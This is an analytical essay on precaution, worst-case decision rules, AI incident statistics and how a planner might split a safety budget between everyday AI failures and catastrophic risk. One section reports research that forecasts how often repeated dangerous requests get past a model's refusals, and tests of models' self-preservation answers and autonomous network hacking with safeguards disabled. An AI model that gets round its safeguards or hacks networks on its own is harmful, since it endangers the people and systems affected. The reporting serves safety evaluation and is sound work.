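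Sunstein (2006) proposed two principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. For irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later. A government might do this by keeping enough trained staff to run a service without AI. For catastrophic harms, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case.

Sunstein's later article makes the second principle depend on how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and on what society gives up by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is less bad. Sunstein would accept that choice if the difference between −5 and −6 were a matter of life and death, but not if it were trivial. A regulator can use Gardiner's conditions to decide when to apply maximin, while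 Sunstein's questions amount to a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities.

An alternative to maximin is minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible regret, meaning how much worse off a person could be than if they had made the best choice. The encyclopedia compares the two rules using the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail. The lake's death counts as −12 and the chemical's side effects as −5. The worst result of adding the chemical is −17, if the lake dies anyway, and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. Adding the chemical is the minimax regret choice, because its largest regret is 5, while doing nothing has a largest regret of 7, the difference between a dead lake and a saved one with side effects. Two cautious regulators using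 different rules could disagree in the same way about an AI safety measure that has side effects and may not work.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates two reasons for attending to the worst case. Ambiguity-aversion means assuming unfavourable probabilities when nobody can give precise ones. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to the worst outcomes for their own sake, and Buchak considers it the better foundation for the precautionary principle. Someone who relied only on ambiguity-aversion would have no reason for special caution once scientists had measured the risk.

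### Does the principle lead to paralysis?

Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle leads to paralysis, because regulating and not regulating both create risks. Phillips-Robins applies this objection to catastrophes. Research on new pathogens might help stop a pandemic or might start one, and AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. Even maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, is hard to apply to pandemics, because no policy rules them out.

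Defenders reply that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This answers the charge of paralysis, but a regulator still has to compare probabilities to find out which danger is greater. Phillips-Robins likewise argues that a regulator can sensibly set the threshold for Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic only by using numbers, and could then use those numbers in a cost-benefit analysis.

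Defenders can answer that a regulator may be able to tell which of two risks is larger without being able to measure either. Phillips-Robins argues that numbers are unavoidable because every choice implies a bet. For example, a person who takes the subway has in effect judged the chance of a terrorist attack to be negligible. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this would not show that the dogs know the true odds.

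### The price of delay

Precaution often means waiting, which can itself do harm. If a government delayed a useful medical AI system for five years, any patients the system could have saved in that time would die. Sunstein makes a similar point about genetically modified food, which could provide cheap nutrition to very poor people. He also argues that removing every worst case from AI would remove extraordinary gains.

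The case for waiting is strongest if the delay will produce information. Researchers may learn enough in a year to replace a guess with an estimate, and a society that waits can usually still adopt the technology later. But later adoption will not help the people who die in the meantime, and the delay will not produce information if nobody does the research.

### Could tiny probabilities take the whole budget?

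Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. It also faces as many other hazards, ranging from bad to extremely bad, with known probabilities between 1% and 90%. Under maximin, the society would pay to eliminate the possible catastrophes first. Eliminating even one might leave it with nothing to spend on an extremely bad hazard that has a 90% chance of happening.

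Cost-benefit analysis has a similar problem. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that price, a project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would be worth $600 million, and anyone who could invent a plausible-sounding danger could claim a large budget. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the tail of possible losses is heavy enough, the usual assumption that each dollar matters more to people as they get poorer can make the expected loss infinite. By that calculation, society should spend almost everything it has on prevention.

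Phillips-Robins replies that people should trust a claim less as its promised benefit grows. A program said to save ten lives may well do so, but an estimate that a program will save billions probably contains a mistake. If a claim becomes 100 times less credible whenever the promised benefit grows tenfold, the expected benefit falls as the promised benefit grows. He recommends starting with cost-benefit analysis but requiring a convincing argument in words for any decision that depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

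The reply works well against invented dangers but less well against a danger that many specialists take seriously, because their agreement is evidence that the estimate is not just a mistake.

### How small a probability deserves study?

A planner who would not ban anything on thin evidence still has to decide which dangers to investigate. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm.

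Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the chance at about one in 100. Price thinks a technology that could kill eight billion people needs a much stricter standard. As a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, based on about 100,000 flights a day and three such accidents a year.

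AI has no natural unit like the flight in aviation. If the limit applied to each release of a new model, the 3,600 releases in the earlier example would carry about a 0.04% chance of ruin over a century. If it applied to each hour that advanced AI was running, the chance would be about 8%.

Price also argues that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction need stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it. Emergency rooms similarly admit many patients who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. One objection is that any imaginary disaster would then demand attention. Price replies that planners have to rely on expertise, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

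Price's argument is stronger for studying a danger than for banning its source, because unnecessary research wastes some salaries and computing time, while a ban might block a cure for cancer. A low bar for study should also apply to disasters that AI might prevent, such as a pandemic. A danger that deserves study doesn't automatically deserve most of the budget, and Price wants researchers on immediate and long-term risks to work together.

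### Numerical limits on large accidents

Regulators of hazardous industries already combine precaution with calculation. For a chemical plant, engineers draw an F–N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The regulator sets a limit line, and the plant complies if its whole curve is on or below that line.

A Dutch guideline for sites with hazardous substances limits F to 10⁻³/N² for accidents that kill at least ten people. This limit is a straight line with a slope of −2 on a graph with logarithmic scales. The table compares it with a line of slope −1 from the same starting point.

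| Deaths in one accident | Dutch guideline (slope −2) | Slope −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10 million years | once in 1 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 1 billion years | once in 10 million years |

If the limit line has a slope of −1, an accident with ten times the death toll must be ten times rarer. Accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people can then cause as many deaths on average as those that kill 10 to 100 and still be within the limit, so this slope reflects no special aversion to large accidents. With a slope of −2, the larger accidents must be a hundred times rarer and can cause only a tenth as many deaths on average. The steeper slope is risk-avoidance in Buchak's sense, since it applies even if engineers know the probabilities well.

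Suppose ten hospitals use AI to set drug doses. If each has its own system, with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a fault that kills ten people, the group just meets the Dutch line. If they share one system, with the same yearly chance of a fault that kills 100, the expected number of deaths is the same, but the risk is ten times what the Dutch line allows. The shared system would still meet the line with a slope of −1. A regulator could use a steep line to justify keeping the systems separate without claiming that a shared fault would be ruinous.

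Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines fixed limits with cost-benefit reasoning. It generally regards a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI regulator could likewise set a maximum risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, and use cost-benefit analysis below it. Developers' own danger thresholds mostly describe what a model can do rather than setting a maximum frequency of disaster.

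F–N limits become much less useful as the possible harm approaches ruin. Extending the Dutch line to eight billion deaths would limit the yearly probability of human extinction to about 1.6 × 10⁻²³. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth far more often than that, roughly once in 100 million years. No test could show that an AI system met such a limit. The limit for killing 99% of humanity would also be almost the same as the limit for killing everyone, although humanity might recover if 1% survived. And because the line counts only deaths in single accidents, it leaves out a permanent tyranny or a gradual loss of human control.

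The Dutch guideline also applies to one site at a time, whereas a single AI model may run in thousands of places, so a regulator would need to set the limit for the model across all its uses. That is feasible when the model is used in hospitals or chemical plants, where the number of people within reach caps the harm and engineers have records of how equipment fails. For an agent that might spread beyond any site, the regulator would have to use Taleb and colleagues' demand for near-certain safety instead, and decide how close to certainty is enough.

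## What can records of past incidents say about the worst cases?

No AI system has ruined a society so far, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the chance of ruin is p each day, the chance of n days without ruin is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives a 95% upper bound on the daily rate of p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

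After 3,000 days without ruin, a little over eight years, the bound is 0.1% a day. A daily chance of 0.1% amounts to a 31% chance of ruin over a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ = 0.31). Lowering the bound to 0.1% a year, the chance of total loss in the first example, would take about 3,000 years without ruin.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the record, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. A single best estimate requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. If every daily rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely, the estimated daily rate after n clean days is 1/(n + 2). After 3,000 clean days, that is about 11% a year. Someone who initially thought ruin almost impossible would get a far lower estimate from the same 3,000 days.

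If the ruinous outcome were human extinction, nobody would survive to record it, so anyone who looks at the record will find no such event, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the record as evidence that the risk is low.

### What incident catalogues measure

Everyday AI failures leave much more data than ruinous ones, so researchers have looked for patterns in their severity. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from July 2014 to February 2025. In the severity ratings they used, 44% of the incidents were negligible, 52% minor, 4% substantial and none severe.

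Even if the ratings are taken at face value, 75 incidents without a severe one are compatible with a rate as high as one severe incident in 25, by the 3/n rule. The ratings also seem to reflect an incident's effect on regulation or society more than physical injury. Analysts did not rate two well-known fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, as severe, yet they gave a "substantial" rating to allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Abraham and colleagues give a severe incident 50 times the weight of a negligible one. With those weights, rerating just the two crashes as severe would make them account for more than a third of the total weight of all 75 incidents.

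The database relies on press reports, which are a poor guide to how many accidents happen. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between the monthly number of these reported collisions and the monthly number of incidents in the database was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. After the self-driving company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to almost none, but the press-based measure of incidents across the industry rose.

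California also collects data on how many miles the cars drive. From December 2020 to November 2024 they drove 23.4 million miles, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or about 1.7 per million miles. This rate is rough because some incidents happened outside California. The monthly count stayed about flat while the rate per mile fell, although the fall could be due to chance. Without the mileage, a regulator could not tell whether a rise in incidents came from worse cars or from more driving.

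Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which has severity ratings for 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5, the top rating. The ratings only rank incidents by severity, so they can't show how much of the damage the worst ten did. If a 5 is five times as bad as a 1, those ten did about 4% as much damage as the 1,166 mild ones. If each step up the scale means ten times the damage, they did about 86 times as much.

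Giudici and colleagues also calculate an index of concentration, which measures how much incidents cluster at particular severity levels. Environmental and infrastructure harms score highest on it, but their incidents cluster at the low levels. A planner who mistook the index for a measure of severity might therefore prioritize the wrong harms.

### A heavy tail of news coverage

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a heavy tail in the number of news reports per incident, after software grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. About 30% of the incidents had a single report, the average was about five, and the largest had 151. The largest incidents roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size reduces the frequency by the same factor. The exponent is about 2.53, which in the usual convention means that incidents with at least ten times as many reports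 are about 34 times rarer.

This power law measures an incident's size by its number of news reports, which can differ greatly from the harm it did. The Medicare portal breach did little damage but led to a prime minister's press conference, while a hospital program that misdiagnosed patients for years might never be reported in the news. Extending the curve would give the chance that an incident gets 1,000 news reports, which is different from the chance that an accident kills 1,000 people.

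The shape of the tail also depends on how the software groups reports. It added a report to an incident only if the report matched every report already there, which tends to split widely reported incidents into several. In a test with 351 known incidents, it produced 476. Zhang and colleagues also tried a looser rule, under which two reports could join through a third that matched both. That rule put more than 260,000 reports into a single "incident".

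### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

Insurers need to know both how often incidents happen and how much they cost. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. The number of incidents therefore roughly quadrupled over the two years, but the ratio of incidents to use fell to about 20% of its starting value. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

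They also think the largest losses from a single incident are growing. In their 2022 example, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results. The solar company alleged that it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars as a result. Lawsuits over deaths could each settle for similar sums.

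A few striking cases cannot show that the tail has become heavier. The largest loss tends to grow with the number of losses, even if losses are no worse on average. With the heavy-tailed claims in the earlier insurance example, quadrupling the number of claims would roughly double the largest one. The rise from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far greater than that, but Trout and colleagues picked those cases as illustrations. The average loss matters too, because a fivefold rise in it would cancel the 80% fall in incidents per use.

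### Extending a curve beyond the data

If every incident had an accurate dollar figure, insurers could fit a curve to the largest losses and extend it to losses nobody has seen. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives the standard formula. Among losses above a high threshold u, the share that exceed some larger amount y is about

(1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

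Here β sets the scale of the losses, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. Suppose the threshold u and β are both $10 million, and an insurer wants to know the chance that a loss above the threshold also exceeds $10 billion. That chance is about 1 in 250,000 if ξ is 0.5 and 1 in 1,000 if ξ is 1. With 50 losses above the threshold, the standard error of ξ would be roughly 0.25, so the insurer often could not tell which value was right.

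Fitting a curve also assumes that the same process produces both moderate and enormous losses, which is an empirical question the curve cannot answer. In Perrier's own model, losses stay at zero until some property of an AI system crosses a critical value, then jump. Records from below that value would hold no information about the losses above it. The model is purely theoretical, and Perrier leaves open whether the property would be computing power, autonomy or something else. But if AI did behave this way, a planner would learn more from tracking that property than from counting past losses.

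### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers can collect better data on a single model, because they can run it as many times as their budget allows. But a safety test may use a few hundred or a few thousand queries, while the public sends billions a day. A dangerous answer that appears once in a million queries will probably not appear in the test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from each test query. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply if someone sends the same request again. They call the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their forecast has five steps:

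1. Collect some test queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give one specific dangerous answer.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. For each of the ten, work out the fraction of test queries that score at least as high. This is 1 in 1,000 for the top score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
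4. Plot the logarithm of this fraction against the score and fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts a nearly straight line for many distributions.
5. Extend the line to 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in public use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of success (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000.

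Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the scores. But the new method's average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

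The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut the model down. A model's answers to these questions may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

Forecasts like these can help divide a safety budget. Suppose a tester has a fixed amount of computing power for finding queries that defeat a model's safeguards. The tester can use a model that needs little computing power to write many queries, or a better model that needs more to write fewer. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the highest probabilities found by the two options differed more than a hundredfold, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

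The experiments covered public use up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but checking it at that scale would have cost too much. They also assume that the model stays the same and that test queries resemble those in public use. But attackers may adapt to a model, and users may find new uses for it. Repeating the forecast with real queries after release would help with changes in use, but forecasts for a new model require new measurements.

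### When a new model makes old data obsolete

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how much can change between models. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the British institute has built, and it has no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over the network, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run.

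Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power. If Sol had failed 12 times in a row, the exact 95% upper bound on its success rate would be 22%. (The 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for small n, gives 25%.) By the same reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes give a 95% lower bound of 78% on its success rate. More runs with Sol would have measured Sol's success rate more precisely but would not have shown what the next model could do.

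*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". In April, the best result had been on a much easier simulated network, where an attack takes 32 steps. The institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

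Success can arrive so suddenly partly because some tasks require a long chain of steps. If a model must get 32 steps right in a row, improving its success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from 3% to 72%. Tests with many separate tasks may therefore give earlier warning. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of hacking ability, the new model solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Sol's score already showed considerable ability.

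The Zero Energy result does not mean that anyone can use the public model to break into a real company, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

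Old data can also make a new model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its permitted tasks. A planner who relied on Sol's record could therefore underestimate what Astra can do and overestimate how often it would misbehave.

Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. They conclude that insurers cannot rely on past losses and should keep testing current systems. For the same reason, fewer days without ruin count toward n in the 3/n rule. If only the 90 days since a model's release are relevant, the bound on its daily rate of ruin is 3.3%, which is too high to rule out even near-certain ruin within a year.

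### Which inputs a planner can measure

| Input to the budget | Basis for an estimate |
|---|---|
| Rate of everyday failures | Measurement, if operators report both incidents and use |
| Cost of ordinary incidents | Measurement, from insurance claims and court awards |
| Rate of a known unwanted behaviour in one model | Forecast from tests, within about a thousandfold increase in queries |
| What the next model will be able to do | Judgement until the model exists, then testing |
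| Chance that a dangerous ability leads to ruin | Judgement |
| How the hazard will change over the coming years | Judgement |

Governments could improve the measurements by requiring AI companies to report incidents along with how much their systems are used, as California does for self-driving cars. Better reporting would help less in estimating the chance of ruin, which can decide how the budget is split. In the first example, a 0.1% yearly chance of total loss cost the country $100 million in expectation, the same as its repairable accidents. The expected loss would be $1 million at 0.001% and $1 billion at 1%. A few years without ruin cannot show which of these chances is closest to the truth.

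## How would a planner divide a fixed safety budget?

A planner who wants to prevent the most expected loss should divide the budget so that the last dollar spent on each use prevents the same expected loss. Suppose the last $1 million spent on everyday failures prevents $8 million of expected loss, and the last $1 million spent on preventing ruin prevents $5 million. Moving $1 million from ruin to everyday failures would then prevent about $3 million more. Each further transfer gains less, because people fix the cheapest problems first, and the planner should stop when the last $1 million prevents the same expected loss in both uses.

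The rule compares how much good the last dollar spent on each danger does, so the larger danger doesn't automatically deserve more money. If nobody knows how to reduce a huge risk, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. The rule also requires a finite value for ruin, so someone who treats ruin as infinitely bad can't use it.

### A budget of $100 million

Suppose a regulator has $100 million and spends x million on recoverable harms and y million on ruin. With no spending, the expected loss would be $1,000 million from recoverable harms and P million from ruin. The loss that remains after spending, in millions, is

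1000·e^(−x/20) + P·e^(−(y + s·x)/50)

The 20 and the 50 set how quickly money reduces each loss. Every $14 million spent on recoverable harms halves the loss from them, and every $35 million spent on ruin halves the loss from it. The spillover, s, measures how much work on recoverable harms also changes the risk of ruin. If s is 0.5, a dollar spent on recoverable harms reduces the risk of ruin as much as 50 cents spent on it directly. If s is −0.5, that dollar undoes 50 cents' worth of work on ruin.

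When P = 1000 and s = 0, the first $1 million prevents about $50 million of loss if spent on recoverable harms (1000/20) and about $20 million if spent on ruin (1000/50), so the regulator starts with recoverable harms. After $18 million, another million spent there also prevents only about $20 million. From then on, the regulator should put 29 cents of each extra dollar into recoverable harms and 71 cents into ruin, because returns fall more slowly for ruin. The final split is 42% for recoverable harms and 58% for ruin.

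The general solution comes from setting the two returns equal. Moving $1 million from ruin to recoverable harms prevents (1000/20)·e^(−x/20) of recoverable loss. It takes $1 million away from ruin but gives s million back through the spillover, so it adds (1 − s)·(P/50)·e^(−(y + s·x)/50) to the loss from ruin. Substituting y = 100 − x and taking logarithms gives

x = [2 + ln(2500 / (P(1 − s)))] / [0.05 + 0.02(1 − s)]

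If the answer is below 0 or above 100, the whole budget goes to one use.

| Case | Split (recoverable/ruin) | Recoverable loss left | Ruin loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 1000, s = 0 | 42/58 | $125 million | $311 million |
| P = 10,000, s = 0 | 9/91 | $645 million | $1,613 million |
| P = 1000, ruin work four times less effective (200 in place of 50) | 51/49 | $78 million | $783 million |
| P = 1000, s = 0.5 | 60/40 | $49 million | $247 million |
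| P = 1000, s = −0.5 | 31/69 | $208 million | $347 million |

None of these numbers comes from data, so only the direction of each shift is meaningful. A larger expected loss from ruin moves money towards preventing ruin, and a positive spillover moves it towards preventing everyday failures.

With a spillover of 0.5, the regulator spends $18 million less on ruin than with no spillover, yet the remaining loss from ruin is lower. Anyone who looked only at the budget headings would wrongly conclude that the regulator had neglected ruin. With a negative spillover, they would overestimate the protection against ruin, because some of the extra money for ruin only repairs damage done by the everyday work. Accident records from other industries and experiments with AI models offer some evidence on whether s is positive or negative.

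Making work to prevent ruin four times less effective moves money to everyday failures, because each dollar spent on that work achieves less. Making it five times more effective (10 in place of 50) also moves money to everyday failures, for a split of 62/38, because a small sum is then enough to remove most of the risk of ruin.

The split depends most on P, which is also the hardest input to measure. If P is below about $17 million, the regulator should spend nothing on preventing ruin, and if it is above about $18.5 billion, the regulator should spend the whole budget on it. Misjudging P in either direction increases total loss. A regulator who chose 42/58 when P was 10,000 would leave 43% more total loss than necessary, and one who chose 9/91 when P was 1,000 would leave 85% more.

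A regulator who thinks the two values of P are equally likely can use their average, 5,500, and split the money 17/83. Averaging is correct here because the loss in a single period is proportional to P, although it exaggerated the danger in the earlier calculation of survival over 1,000 years. The average is always closer to the high estimate than a typical guess would be, so people who expect a very large loss strongly influence the split even if they are a minority.

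### The price of a life

In the first case in the table, the last $1 million prevents about $6 million of loss in either use, so the budget is too small. If the regulator could raise the budget, it should do so until the last dollar prevents one dollar of loss, at about $228 million. Economists have mostly studied how large the total budget should be, and only for ruin. To answer that question, they need to put a dollar value on lost lives.

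The usual price put on preventing one death is the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that officials estimate it from what people say they would pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or from how much more employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

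These figures describe small risks. Almost nobody would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death, and few people could pay that much to avoid it. Using the same figure for a 1% chance of death means extrapolating to a risk 100 times larger than those in the usual surveys.

### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) makes that extension. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $85,000). He compares AI with COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to it, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

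In Jones's main example, humanity faces a one-time 1% risk of extinction in ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The example gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. If the risk were 0.1% and the other inputs matched the main example, the best spending would be zero.

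The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value Jones places on a life. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person at present incomes. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's value. The formula appears to include the effect of all ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it included the full cost, the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best spending in the main example would be zero. The 8% average comes from the same formula, so the same caution applies to it.

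Large spending could still be worthwhile, because the main example assumes that spending reduces the risk very little. A program that cost 1% of GDP for one year, or $850 a person, would pay for itself if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.991%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not give the exact figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His claim is plausible if such a program exists.

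### A case that ignores distant generations

Shulman and Thornley also argue for much higher spending, but on a wider set of dangers. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent countless future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't base its policy on this argument, since it could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and most voters would refuse to make them. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify the higher spending.

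In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They use earlier estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade, and judge that these would lower the risk of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points.

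That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the government's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive now. The measures therefore pass the test even without counting benefits to future generations or people in other countries.

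The reduction of 0.1 points is a judgement, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The measures would not be worth their cost if they lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of that cost, so the total is a poor guide to how much to spend on AI.

Pandemic measures meant to prevent ruin also reduce recoverable harm, a spillover that the budget model leaves out. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the measures they propose would be worth the money even if they only prevented pandemics about as bad as COVID-19, which happen roughly once a century. A government can therefore justify them from experience, without having to estimate the probability of something unprecedented.

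### What "10% of consumption" buys

*The Economics of p(doom)* estimates how much consumption people would give up to eliminate the danger. In one case, there is a 1% chance that AI causes extinction as soon as it takes over the main decisions in society, and a 1% chance that an initially safe AI causes it 50 years later. With logarithmic utility, people would give up at least 10% of their consumption every year, forever, to eliminate both risks. The share ranges from about 12% to 98%, depending on how fast the economy grows and how much people care about the future.

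These percentages are the most that people would pay for complete safety, which is not available at any price. They also apply only after AI has taken over. The paper presents the case as matching the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the overall risk below 0.01%. To match that estimate, the paper assumes only a one-in-200 chance that AI ever takes over. Someone with those views would therefore pay far less than 10% today, before knowing whether AI will take over.

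### How much risk does a dollar remove?

Estimates of how effectively spending reduces risk vary widely. In Jones's main example, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower the risk of disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points, about 20 times as much. The comparison is rough because Shulman and Thornley's figure also covers nuclear war and pandemics, and includes disasters that some people would survive. Neither estimate is based on measurements of what past spending achieved.

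Two of Jones's shorter calculations show how much the assumed inputs can vary. In the paper, he assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, and that the risk is 1%. He multiplies these by the value of a life, which is 180 times a year's consumption, and gets spending of 1.8% of GDP. In slides from July 2025, he assumes that spending is ten times as effective and the risk ten times smaller, and gets 1.8% again. The slides' closing list of open questions includes what evidence there is that such spending works.

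Some spending might even increase the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) noted that people who work on reducing AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse. For example, a method that makes models more obedient might also make them more useful and speed up their development. In the budget model, a negative s means that everyday work raises the risk of ruin, but the model assumes that money spent directly on preventing ruin always reduces that risk.

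A planner could learn how effective safety projects are by funding several small ones and measuring intermediate results, such as how often a monitoring system catches a planted fault. The planner still wouldn't know how much each project lowers the probability of ruin, but could identify projects that achieve nothing.

### When the expected loss is infinite

Under Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, the earlier result that a heavy enough tail can make the expected loss infinite, a planner would not need to choose a value for P. For example, suppose a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of their income, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99%.

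| Income lost | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Each row is ten times less likely than the one before but contributes ten times as much to the total. If the table continued forever, the total would be infinite. The value of moving a dollar into those disasters would also be infinite, so no cost-benefit analysis could set a limit on spending.

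According to the journalist Ronald Bailey, the economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman assumes societies are so averse to risk that they would spend unlimited amounts to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. Governments don't treat the risk from asteroids that way, for example. Defenders of Weitzman could answer that governments may be making a mistake.

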